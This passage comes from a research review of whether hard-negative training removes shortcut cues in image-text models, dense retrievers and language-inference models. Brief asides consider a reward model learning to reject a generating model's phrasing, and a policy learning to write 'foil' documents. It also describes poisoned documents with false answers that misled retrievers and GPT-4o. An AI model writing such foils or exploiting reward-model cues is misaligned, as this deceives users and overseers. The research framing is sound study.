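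SugarCrepe introduces a replacement benchmark of the same name. ChatGPT wrote fluent captions meant to be wrong, and people removed any that fit the picture. The researchers then selected examples so that plausibility and grammar ratings favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one. The paper concludes that the older benchmarks had "hugely overestimated" the benefit of hard negatives.

Some benefit remains on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, where NegCLIP scores 76.5% and CLIP 62.7%, according to *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025). But NegCLIP was fine-tuned on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's photos. In a cleaner comparison using other images, fine-tuning on detailed captions without hard negatives raised the score from 62.7% to 68.8%, and adding one wrong caption per picture raised it only to 70.6%. Most of the gain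 therefore came from the extra training and better captions. Hard negatives contributed more, five points, when the researchers joined two pictures and swapped words between their captions.

### When a harmless edit looks wrong

SugarCrepe still tests only whether a model rejects wrong captions. Kamath and colleagues added hard positives, which are edited captions that still fit the picture. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat". They made 28,748 swaps like this one and 27,443 replacements, such as "near" for "next to".

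A model passes an example if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. It is brittle on an example if it scores the wrong caption between the two correct ones, even though those two say the same thing. Random ranking would give 33.3% on both measures. In a sample, people ranked the captions correctly in 97% of the replacement examples and all of the swap examples.

| Model | Edits in training | Replacements passed | Brittle on replacements | Swaps passed | Brittle on swaps |
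|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 46.8 | 23.2 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | wrong reorderings | 52.1 | 21.5 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| CREPE-Swap | wrong swaps | 50.4 | 19.8 | 56.7 | 26.0 |
| CREPE-Replace | wrong replacements | 53.9 | 23.9 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| SVLC | wrong replacements | 44.5 | 39.9 | 61.6 | 20.8 |
| DAC-LLM | wrong replacements | 48.9 | 40.1 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Kamath and colleagues, negatives only | wrong edits of both types | 55.7 | 21.0 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
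| The same with hard positives | wrong and harmless edits of both types | 58.0 | 16.9 | 61.1 | 22.9 |

The models were most brittle on the type of edit they had trained on. The five models trained on wrong replacements, including two that the table omits, averaged 33.2% brittleness on replacements, ten points above CLIP. The two models trained on wrong swaps or reorderings averaged 26.2% brittleness on swaps, compared with 21.7% for CLIP.

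DAC-LLM's results show how misleading a test without hard positives can be. The model ranked the original caption above the wrong replacement 87.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for CLIP. When the harmless edit also had to rank above the wrong one, DAC-LLM's score fell to 48.9%, only two points above CLIP's. Most of the fine-tuned models still passed more examples than CLIP, so hard negatives usually did more good than harm here.

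Some hard positives are awkward English. More than a fifth of the replacements change "in" to "within", as in "white horse within field", and a model may score such a caption lower just because the wording is unusual. But that wouldn't explain why DAC-LLM is so much more brittle than CLIP on the same captions.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the brittleness to what they call perturbation detection. If every edited caption in the training data is wrong, rejecting edited captions fits the data as well as checking captions against the picture, so the repair creates a new cue. A model's input doesn't include a caption's history, so the model can detect editing only from traces such as clumsy grammar or an unlikely scene. The success of the blind models on older benchmarks shows that such traces were common. DAC-LLM's average scores fit this explanation. They were 0.160 for original captions,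 0.134 for wrong replacements and 0.131 for harmless ones, so harmless edits lowered the score slightly more than wrong ones.

Wrong labels may add to the problem. Peleg and colleagues point out that swapping words within a caption can leave it true, since a "black and gray backpack" is also a gray and black one. Training on such a caption as a negative teaches the model to reject a correct paraphrase. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) describes generating 2.07 million negative captions with prompts designed to avoid this mistake.

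A reward model could learn to do the same. If developers make all their hard negatives by having one language model insert errors into good solutions, the reward model may learn to reject solutions because of the language model's phrasing.

### Adding hard positives to training

One remedy is to train on harmless edits as well. Kamath and colleagues had a language model write one for each of 591,753 captions and paired it with a wrong edit. Compared with training on wrong edits alone, brittleness fell from 21.0% to 16.9% on replacements and from 25.1% to 22.9% on swaps, still slightly above CLIP's. The share of examples passed rose by 2.3 points on replacements and 0.6 on swaps. But accuracy at ranking the original caption above a wrong replacement fell from 73.9% to 69.0%. A model trained only on harmless edits scored 58.5% on that measure, below CLIP, apparently because it had learned that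 edits never matter.

It is less clear whether looser paraphrases help. Kamath and colleagues write that adding them to SVLC's training made the model more oversensitive, but in their results, brittleness rose from 20.8% to 22.8% on swaps and fell from 39.9% to 29.8% on replacements.

Peleg and colleagues had more success with varied correct captions. They tested on SugarCrepe++, which extends SugarCrepe by requiring a correct paraphrase to also score higher than the wrong caption. In their two-picture design, adding more correct captions raised the score on replacements from 68.7% to 74.2% and on swaps from 53.7% to 59.0%. The model became much worse at finding the right caption for an ordinary photo, but alternating with standard CLIP training restored this ability.

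### From one kind of edit to another

Swaps and replacements are related enough to serve as a rough test of level 3, transfer within a cue family, because both detect a model that compares a caption with a picture only loosely.

Training on wrong replacements seems to help with swaps. CREPE-Replace passed 57.7% of the swap examples, about the same as CREPE-Swap and eight points more than CLIP. Further training on captions explains only part of the gain over CLIP, since the model trained on harmless edits alone reached 51.2%. But a model can often reject "the open cat and the crouched door" without using the picture, and hard positives don't expose this weakness because "the open door and the crouched cat" is plausible. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from getting better at recognizing absurd sentences.

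There is little sign of transfer in the other direction, from swaps to replacements. CREPE-Swap passed 50.4% of the replacement examples, compared with 49.8% for the model trained only on harmless edits. In Peleg and colleagues' single-picture experiment, adding wrong captions made by swapping words raised the SugarCrepe++ score on swaps from 49.8% to 55.0% but lowered it on replacements from 69.6% to 66.6%.

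Kamath and colleagues also conclude that oversensitivity spreads from one type of edit to the other, but the evidence is thin. The five models trained on replacements averaged 23.2% brittleness on swaps, only 1.5 points above CLIP, and two of them were less brittle than CLIP. Models trained on swaps or reorderings were less brittle than CLIP on replacements.

Their finding that the benefit of hard positives doesn't carry over from one type of edit to another has better support. A model trained on wrong and harmless replacements was brittle on 26.5% of swaps, slightly more than CREPE-Replace, which had seen no harmless edits. A model trained on wrong and harmless swaps was brittle on 18.6% of replacements, close to CREPE-Swap's 19.8%. Developers who use hard positives to prevent over-rejection may therefore need them for each type of edit.

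Image-text models thus reach level 1 on new pictures with familiar edits, and level 2 on SugarCrepe's more fluent swaps, though the gain there can be small. The evidence for level 3 comes mainly from the step from replacements to swaps. Results on negation, which NegCLIP's reordered captions don't target, are less encouraging. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that training on negated captions raised NegCLIP's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 27.6 points to 56.2%. NegCLIP must therefore have started at 28.6%, well below the original CLIP's 39.2%.

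## Do search models trained on hard negatives stop relying on surface matches?

Developers have trained search models on hard negatives since at least 2020, and researchers have since tested such models for several kinds of surface matching. Most of the models in question are dense retrievers. A dense retriever turns every document in a collection into a vector in advance. When a query arrives, it turns the query into a vector too and returns the documents whose vectors lie closest. The score of document d for query q is usually the dot product of the two vectors:

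s(q, d) = f(q) · g(d)

Here f encodes queries and g encodes documents. Training uses a contrastive loss such as InfoNCE, with a relevant passage as the match and other passages as non-matches.

Hard negatives usually make a retriever more accurate, but ordinary accuracy scores can't show whether they also stop it from relying on surface matches.

### Where the negatives come from

In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oguz, Min and colleagues (2020) trained a search model, DPR, with hard negatives. These were passages that lacked the answer but ranked highly under BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. For the query "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", a passage that mentions the Italian town's twinning with Gonesse, in France, is a correct result. A passage that only places Leonessa in the province of Rieti would be a hard negative, and one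 about ice hockey would be an easy negative. DPR also learned from passages that belonged to other questions in the same training batch. Adding one BM25 negative per question improved the results substantially, but adding a second did not help further. DPR beat BM25 by 9 to 19 percentage points at getting a useful passage into the top 20 results.

An irrelevant passage that a keyword search ranks highly may be easy for the model in training to reject. ANCE, introduced in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), therefore warms up on BM25 negatives, then searches the collection with the current model and draws negatives from the top 200 results. These negatives become outdated as the model improves, so ANCE re-encodes the whole collection and picks new ones every 10,000 steps, according to *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with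 Hard Negatives* (2021).

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) summarizes the argument for ANCE: BM25 negatives bias a model towards imitating keyword search, and negatives from the same batch are too easy for it to learn much from. ANCE scored 0.330 on MS MARCO, a large set of real search queries, while the best traditional system scored 0.240. These scores are mean reciprocal ranks, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Later retrievers score higher, but mining negatives with a model remains common.

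### Many mined negatives are right answers

A model's top results also contain many relevant passages that nobody labelled. MS MARCO's annotators looked at a few passages per query and marked the relevant ones, and developers treat every other passage as irrelevant. *CA-HNM* (2026) points out that an unlabelled passage may still be relevant. *RocketQA* (2020) checked top-ranked passages that had no label and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. Its model scored 26.03 on MS MARCO (reciprocal rank times 100) when trained on such passages as negatives, compared with 32.39 when trained on easy negatives from the same batch. RocketQA therefore filters the candidates with a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the query and the passage together.

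Later methods use filters that need less compute. *KoVRE* (2026) lists several, including one that discards any candidate that scores too close to the known right answer. This makes the data cleaner but also removes some of the hardest true negatives.

In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models check the labels instead. GPT-4o-mini flagged negatives that seemed to be right answers, and the stronger GPT-4o reviewed them. GPT-4o confirmed at least one false negative for 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO queries, or 67%, although the paper's text gives the figure as 56%. The share was 33% for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, and 3% for a dataset of scientific papers.

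The researchers then trained a small retriever, E5, on different versions of the data and tested it on seven datasets it hadn't trained on. They measured nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. E5 scored 0.425 when trained on the original data, 0.431 when the false negatives were deleted, and 0.445 when they were relabelled as correct answers. With a larger retriever, deletion lowered the score from 0.441 to 0.433, while relabelling raised it to 0.454. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra correct examples, much as varied correct captions helped image-text models.

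The new labels are far from perfect. On 670 pairs that people also judged, GPT-4o's agreement with the human judgments was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For a question asking whether *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur* is a food magazine, GPT-4o also accepted a passage about a different magazine, *Food & Wine*.

Some developers now write negatives instead of mining them. *Modular Expert Merging for Biomedical Retrieval* (2026) uses GPT-5 to write passages that stay similar to the query on the surface but change the meaning. This should reduce false negatives, but it brings back the risk that a model learns to recognize GPT-5's style.

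### How accuracy can rise while a cue survives

Suppose a toy retriever gives a passage one point for each mention of the name in the query and *a* points for containing the answer. The passages about Gonesse and Rieti each mention Leonessa once, but only the Gonesse passage contains the answer, so it scores 1 + *a* and the Rieti passage scores 1. The point for the name cancels out, as a shared opening does in a preference pair, so training on these passages raises *a* but not the bonus for the name.

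Training on a negative that repeats the town's name more often than the right passage would lower the model's bonus for name matches. But the same batch also contains passages about other towns, and the name is the easiest way to reject those, so they raise the bonus again. Robinson and colleagues' proof that a contrastive model drops a shared feature doesn't apply here, because it requires all the negatives to share the feature.

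Suppose a ends up at 2. The retriever now ranks the Gonesse passage above the Rieti one, and its accuracy on ordinary queries improves. But a passage that mentions Leonessa four times without answering the question still outscores the correct passage, 4 points to 3.

### Collapse of Dense Retrievers

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) looked for surviving cues of this kind. The researchers started from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia texts with labelled facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. They used templates to turn the facts into queries, including the one about Leonessa. They kept only facts that a single sentence states in full, so they could move, remove or surround that sentence without changing anything else. Each test used 250 queries and two documents per query.

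One test compared a document that opens with the sentence containing the answer to one that opens with another sentence about the same subject. DPR's keyword negatives train a model on almost exactly this contrast. The two Dragon models, the most accurate of the six main retrievers, scored documents with the answer clearly higher. Plain Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text with only in-batch negatives, scored them lower.

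In four other tests, both documents contained the answer and differed only in a surface feature. All the retrievers favoured the same side.

| Feature | Document with the higher score | Document with the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The answering sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the text |
| Position | The answering sentence comes first | The answering sentence comes last |
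| Literal match | The subject's name as the query writes it | Another form of the name |
| Repetition | Two added sentences repeat the name | Two added sentences don't mention it |

Fayyaz and colleagues report the differences as paired t statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, dividing t by about 16 gives the average difference in standard deviations. When a query used the short form of a name, Dragon+ scored documents with the short form higher than documents with the long form (t = 16.6, or roughly one standard deviation). Length, position and literal matching had the largest effects, often larger than that of the answer itself, while repetition had a smaller effect.

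Some of this is reasonable behaviour. A single sentence that answers the question may well be a better search result than a page that contains the same sentence. It becomes a problem when the surface features outweigh the answer. The researchers tested for this by combining those features. One document, the foil, gave the subject's name twice and then a sentence that mentioned the subject but not the answer. The other had the answering sentence in the middle of eight sentences about something unrelated. For a query about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title and then mentioned the game's mixed reviews. The other document gave the answer, Ubisoft, in the middle of a text about a Nigerian town.

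Random guessing would pick the document with the answer half the time, but the six main retrievers picked it only 0.4% to 2.4% of the time. Two models that need more computing resources did little better. ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for each token, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR-8B reached 8.0%. These figures show that the surface features together can outweigh the answer almost every time. They don't measure how often retrievers fail on ordinary pages, because the document with the answer was deliberately made mostly off topic.

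The researchers also gave the documents to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and asked them the questions. With the answering document, the models were right 93.6% and 88.0% of the time, respectively. With the foil, accuracy was slightly lower than with no document, partly because the models sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. A poisoned foil, which added a false answer such as Electronic Arts instead of Ubisoft, lowered accuracy more. The paper reports a 34% drop compared with giving no document. Five of the six main retrievers scored the poisoned document above the true one every time, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of cases. Few web pages look like these foils unless someone writes them on purpose, but a policy could learn to write their equivalent.

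### Can hard negatives take the blame?

Fayyaz and colleagues don't say which negatives most of their retrievers were trained on. Plain Contriever was trained with only in-batch negatives. The other five main models were trained on labelled search data, where mined negatives are common, so most of them were probably trained on some. But the models also differ in architecture, pretraining and data, and the study has no pair that differs only in its negatives.

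The closest comparison is between plain Contriever and the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. Fine-tuning doubled its nDCG@10 on Natural Questions from 0.25 to 0.50. Its accuracy on the foil test went from 0.4% to 0.8%, which is one more query out of 250, and its preference for the short form of a name over the long one went from t = 13.3 to 14.3. The model became much better at search, but these biases stayed about as strong. Fine-tuning changed the labels and the type of data as well as the negatives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hard negatives on these biases.

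Some training may even strengthen these shortcuts. Fayyaz and colleagues cite Coelho and colleagues, who found that the preference for early evidence appears during contrastive pretraining and gets worse with fine-tuning on MS MARCO. They also cite Ram and colleagues, who found that supervised retrievers learn to rely heavily on words shared with the query.

The design of the tests suggests why mined negatives would miss these cues. A document stays relevant when its answer moves to the last line, so developers can't label the moved version as a negative. They would need to pair long, correct documents that have late answers with short, wrong documents that repeat the name. The foil test consists of such pairs, which could serve as training data. Mining picks negatives by their score and doesn't change the correct passages, so it would produce such pairs only by chance.

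### Negation

Fayyaz and colleagues say little about the training negatives, but tests of negation include models whose hard negatives are well documented. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) contains 2,556 pairs of documents that differ mainly in a negation. In one pair, the first document says that stainless steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it did so throughout the Americas. Each pair comes with two queries, such as which countries replaced nickel and which did not, and each query fits only one of the documents. A model passes a pair if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs.

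DPR scored 6.8%, and two versions of RocketQA scored 9.1% and 7.8%. They did worse than guessing because a retriever that ignores the negation gives the two documents almost identical vectors. The document with the slightly higher score then tends to rank first for both queries, which counts as a failure. Hard negatives had helped both systems find relevant passages, but MS MARCO contains little negation, so training on negatives mined from it could hardly help them distinguish passages that differ in negation.

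RocketQA's cross-encoders scored 26.3% and 22.4%, about the same as guessing. This matters for reward models because they also read both texts together. That lets a model check a "not" against the question, but evidently doesn't ensure that it learns to.

Newer models do better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the original results and found that GritLM, a retriever with 7 billion parameters, reached 39.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that ranked the documents directly, reached 77.3%. Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems handle negation. But they suggest that a stronger general model can remove much of a weakness without training on negatives that target it.

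### From one kind of negation to another

In the replication, training on NevIR's own examples raised a standard retriever's score from 11.1% to 50.1% and that of MonoT5, a cross-encoder, from 34.9% to 71.3%. To test whether the models had learned about negation in general, van den Elsen and colleagues used ExcluIR, a dataset of queries that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" They trained four models on each dataset and tested them on the other.

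Only MonoT5 improved on ExcluIR after training on NevIR and on NevIR after training on ExcluIR. The standard retriever, the ColBERT model and Mistral-7B, a language model trained to rank documents, improved on each dataset only when the training data included examples from it. Training on both datasets together gave the best or nearly the best results on both.

The researchers credit MonoT5's size and the fact that it processes the query and document together. But Mistral-7B also processes them together and is about thirty times as large, so these two factors can't be the whole explanation. With only one model of each type, the difference could also come from the training settings or from how much room each model had to improve.

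The two datasets also differ more than their shared label suggests. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) sorted the examples by type in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*. NevIR consists mostly of plain negation ("not"), prefixes and suffixes ("un-") and words with a negative meaning ("refuse"), while more than 81% of ExcluIR consists of exclusions. Whether this counts as a failure at level 3, within a cue family, or at level 4 depends on whether "not" and exclusion words like "besides" belong to the same family, and for most of these retrievers they apparently don't.

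Models seem to transfer more widely when their training data are varied. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that started from the same encoder, MPNet. NegMPNet had trained mostly on sentences with "not" added to the main verb. HedgeMPNet, the paper's own model, trained on four kinds of negation as negatives and on hedged sentences, such as ones with "probably" added, as matches. The last column gives the average score on ordinary retrieval tasks.

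| Model | NevIR (chance 25) | ExcluIR (chance 50) | Ordinary retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 8.1 | 69.3 | 43.1 |
| NegMPNet | 18.1 | 46.8 | 36.1 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.6 | 73.1 | 35.8 |

The narrow training raised scores on NevIR but pushed scores on ExcluIR below chance, so improving the handling of one form of negation seems to have worsened the handling of another. The varied training improved scores on both, although it included neither dataset. HedgeMPNet was also trained on more examples, but Truong and colleagues report that it still scored higher when they trained it on similar amounts of data.

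Petcu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a standard retriever on about 1,500 examples, written by GPT-4o-mini to cover all the types in their taxonomy. The retriever scored 40% on NevIR, compared with 52% after training on NevIR itself. Some of the gain may come from the new examples following NevIR's format. The examples are also noisy, and people ranked only 66% of the pairs correctly.

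### What the repair costs

Both of Truong and colleagues' negation-trained models got worse at ordinary retrieval, though the hedged matches reduced the loss a little. On a smaller set of tasks, MPNet's retrieval score fell from 48.5 to 30.9 after training with negations alone and to 34.6 after training with both negations and hedged matches.

The damage to ordinary search can be severe, although Weller and colleagues described it as slight. In Petcu and colleagues' experiment, the standard retriever's score on MS MARCO was 0.35 after one pass through the NevIR training data, 0.17 after six and 0.06 after twenty. The last fourteen passes added only one point to its NevIR accuracy, which was already 51%, and left it very poor at ordinary search. With Petcu and colleagues' own varied data, the MS MARCO score fell even further, to 0.03.

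Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the damaged retriever no longer matched exact terms. Given a query about one person, it returned documents about other well-known people. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* lists literal matching as a bias, but a search engine needs it, because a page about the wrong person is almost never the right result. Shared words don't help a model tell the right document from a negative with nearly all the same words, so training on such negatives teaches it to ignore shared words, even though they matter in most searches.

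Stopping training earlier reduces the loss in MS MARCO performance. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average of NevIR and MS MARCO scores, MonoT5 kept its NevIR accuracy (71.6%) and its MS MARCO score rose from 0.16 to 0.30. The standard retriever's MS MARCO score recovered only to 0.20. Mistral-7B's stayed stable throughout training, although that test covered only 87 queries.

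## In language inference, do counterexamples to one heuristic remove the others?

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the premise makes the hypothesis true), contradiction (the premise makes it false) or neutral. Researchers can generate counterexamples to a shortcut from templates, so they can easily leave some kinds out of training and test on them later.

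The standard training sets are SNLI, with 570,000 pairs, and MNLI, with 433,000. Crowdworkers wrote hypotheses to fit each label for a given premise, and their habits left cues to the label. One cue is word overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", whose words all appear in the premise. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

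Another cue is a giveaway word in the hypothesis. In SNLI, the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts a premise about an older man with glasses. Words like "no" and "never" are so common in contradictions that a model can often guess the label without the premise. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it labelled 69.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

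### Thirty kinds of sentence pair

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test set called HANS around three shortcuts, which they call heuristics. The table gives how many MNLI training pairs support each heuristic and how many contradict it. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was trained on MNLI, and the last column shows how often it then gave the right label where the heuristic fails.

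| Heuristic | What it takes the premise to imply | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

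Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it. HANS has ten templates per heuristic, with 1,000 examples of each template. The heuristic gives the right label for five of the templates and the wrong label for the other five. Examples it gets wrong act as hard negatives, and examples it gets right act as hard positives.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set and at least 95% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics give the correct label. On the pairs where they give the wrong label, it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, and three older types of model scored 11% or less. Crowdworkers scored 76% on HANS, with about equal accuracy on both labels, and linguists scored 97%.

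McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples of the same thirty subcases to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% for all three heuristics and both labels, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that ignores word order still scored only 26% on misleading overlap pairs, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. BERT could have memorized the templates, so its perfect score establishes only level 1.

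### What happened to the withheld subcases

To test for memorization, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they withheld six of the thirty subcases from training, one per label for each heuristic, and tested the model on those six. Across the five experiments, they held out every subcase once.

On the fifteen misleading subcases, BERT's average accuracy was 12% after ordinary training and 56% when the training data included the other kinds of counterexample. ESIM, an older model without BERT's pretraining, went from 1% to 35%. So the training transferred considerably within the family. But BERT's accuracy on the fifteen withheld subcases with true entailments fell from 98% to 73%.

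The results vary widely around the averages. In six cases, the withheld subcases included both labels for the same construction, so better judgement can be distinguished from a greater tendency to reject. The arrows show the change from BERT trained on MNLI alone to BERT trained with the other HANS subcases.

| Withheld construction | False entailments rejected | True entailments accepted |
|---|---|---|
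| Prepositional phrase, such as "behind the manager" | 25% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Relative clause, such as "who the tourists saw" | 18% → 84% | 99% → 100% |
| Adverb, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 8% → 84% | 100% → 96% |
| Clause introduced by "unless" or "because" | 50% → 100% | 100% → 3% |
| Clause after a verb such as "said" or "remembered" | 22% → 98% | 99% → 43% |
| Main clause beside an "unless" or "although" clause | 0% → 17% | 100% → 97% |

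In the first three rows, BERT did learn to distinguish the two labels. For example, it learned that "Probably the artists saw the authors" doesn't imply that the artists saw the authors, but that the same sentence with "certainly" does. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other counterexamples taught BERT to rely on the adverb instead of the constituent heuristic.

The fourth row would look like perfect transfer in a test without hard positives. BERT rejected inferences like the one from "Unless the senators ran" to "The senators ran", but it also rejected nearly every valid inference like the one from "Because the banker ran" to "The banker ran". In the last row, it mostly relied on the heuristic.

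Transfer could also fail when the training data contained a similar construction with the opposite label. When the training data included false passive entailments but not true ones, BERT's accuracy on the true ones fell from 100% to zero, probably because it had learned to treat the passive itself as a sign of non-entailment. When the data included only the true passives, BERT labeled every false one an entailment. Sentences with "and" showed a similar effect. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" doesn't imply that the presidents saw the tourists. When the training data included true entailments from sentences with "and" but withheld false ones like this, accuracy on the false ones fell from 39% to 8%.

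McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on other researchers' dataset of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. HANS contains no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. Adding the HANS-like examples raised accuracy on misleading short sentences from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%, possibly because HANS sentences are mostly short. The model still accepted all the true entailments.

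### Training against one heuristic

Every withheld-subcase experiment still trained BERT on some counterexamples to all three heuristics. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) came closer to training against only one heuristic in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They swapped the subject and object in MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labelled the second sentence as not following from the first and added up to 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's training data.

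Adding counterexamples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on sentence pairs with misleading word overlap from 28% to 73%, and 405 examples worked almost as well as 1,215. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, accuracy rose from 19% to 100%. It also improved on many constructions absent from the added examples, including relative clauses (from 33% to 83%) and prepositional phrases (from 41% to 89%). Accuracy on passives reached only 13%. Adding pairs with the words of both sentences shuffled and labels assigned at random did not help.

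Min and colleagues argue that BERT already represented word order after pretraining, but that MNLI examples rarely required it to use that information for inference. If so, a few hundred examples could be enough to get BERT to use word order more generally. Passives may be different because BERT represented them poorly to begin with.

Counterexamples to lexical overlap weakened that heuristic across several constructions but left the two narrower ones, subsequence and constituent, almost intact. Accuracy on misleading subsequence pairs rose from 5% to 23%, while accuracy on true entailments of that type fell from 99% to 85%. The average over both labels rose only from 52% to 54%, so most of the apparent gain came from rejecting more pairs regardless of the correct label. For the constituent heuristic, the average rose by less than two points. For lexical overlap, it rose from 62% to 75%,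 even though accuracy on true entailments fell from 96% to 77%.

The results also vary between training runs. Min and colleagues' baseline of 28% is an average over 100 runs, while McCoy and colleagues' BERT scored 16% on the same pairs. Small changes in the withheld-subcase results may therefore be noise, but a jump from 8% to 84% probably is not.

### A few counterexamples can be enough, but some are needed

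*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) investigated how much models learn from the few counterexamples already in MNLI. It reported 727 non-entailment pairs, about 0.2% of the training data, in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably by a stricter criterion.

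Pretrained models learned from this small minority, and better-pretrained ones learned more. BERT scored 62.5% overall on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The large version of RoBERTa, which has a similar design but was trained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. A copy of BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%.

Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most word overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs made no difference. They conclude that pretraining helps models generalize from rare counterexamples but doesn't let them extrapolate to patterns they have never seen.

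This fits Min and colleagues' results. Adding examples of one construction can improve performance on others in the same family, especially when the data already contain a few examples of them. But without any counterexamples from the family, even a good pretrained model follows the cue.

The 727 pairs also give some evidence about transfer between heuristics, since 85% of them contradict only the broad overlap heuristic. BERT's accuracy was 75.8% on the overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part. Training on several related datasets at once raised the overlap score to 89.5% but the subsequence score only to 53.1%.

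A model may need new counterexamples to the same cue when the task changes. In paraphrase detection, models tend to label two questions as paraphrases if they contain the same words. Tu and colleagues trained BERT on paraphrases together with inference data that included the 30,000 HANS examples, then tested it on questions with swapped words. It scored 45.9% with HANS and 45.3% without it. Removing the 228 counterexamples from the paraphrase data lowered the score to 38.2%. However, the model used a separate final layer for each dataset, which may have limited transfer between the tasks.

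Longer training also helped. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Developers who stop training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned from its hard negatives.

BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than current models, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3 models to follow instructions. One method was direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On one test, average accuracy fell from 40.1% to 37.1% when the share of training data with a spurious correlation rose from 10% to 90%. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 4.2 points and the 3-billion-parameter model lost 1.6. Varying how common a cue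 is doesn't test transfer to new cues, so the best evidence on transfer still comes from the older models.

### Inoculation and its limits

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied why models fail on challenge sets. They briefly trained a model on a few challenge examples, then tested it again on both the challenge set and the original test set. If both scores are then high, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If the challenge score stays low, the model itself may be unable to handle them. If the original score falls, the two datasets probably conflict.

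One challenge set adds "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which reduces word overlap without changing the meaning. Another adds "and false is not true", which introduces a negation word. After training on only 100 examples of either kind, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its challenge and original scores while remaining accurate on MNLI. Training on misspelled words barely helped.

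The success with added phrases is weak evidence of a general repair. Each test used the same phrase as the training examples, so a model could pass by learning to ignore that phrase. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the misleading sentence always came last, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models learned to exploit its position. Inoculation also closed the whole gap on a set of problems about numbers, but a baseline with three simple rules scores over 80% on that set. Learning such rules would explain why the models' MNLI accuracy fell substantially.

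*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar trade-off when it fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples of inference from tables. The model improved on the altered examples but got worse at the original task.

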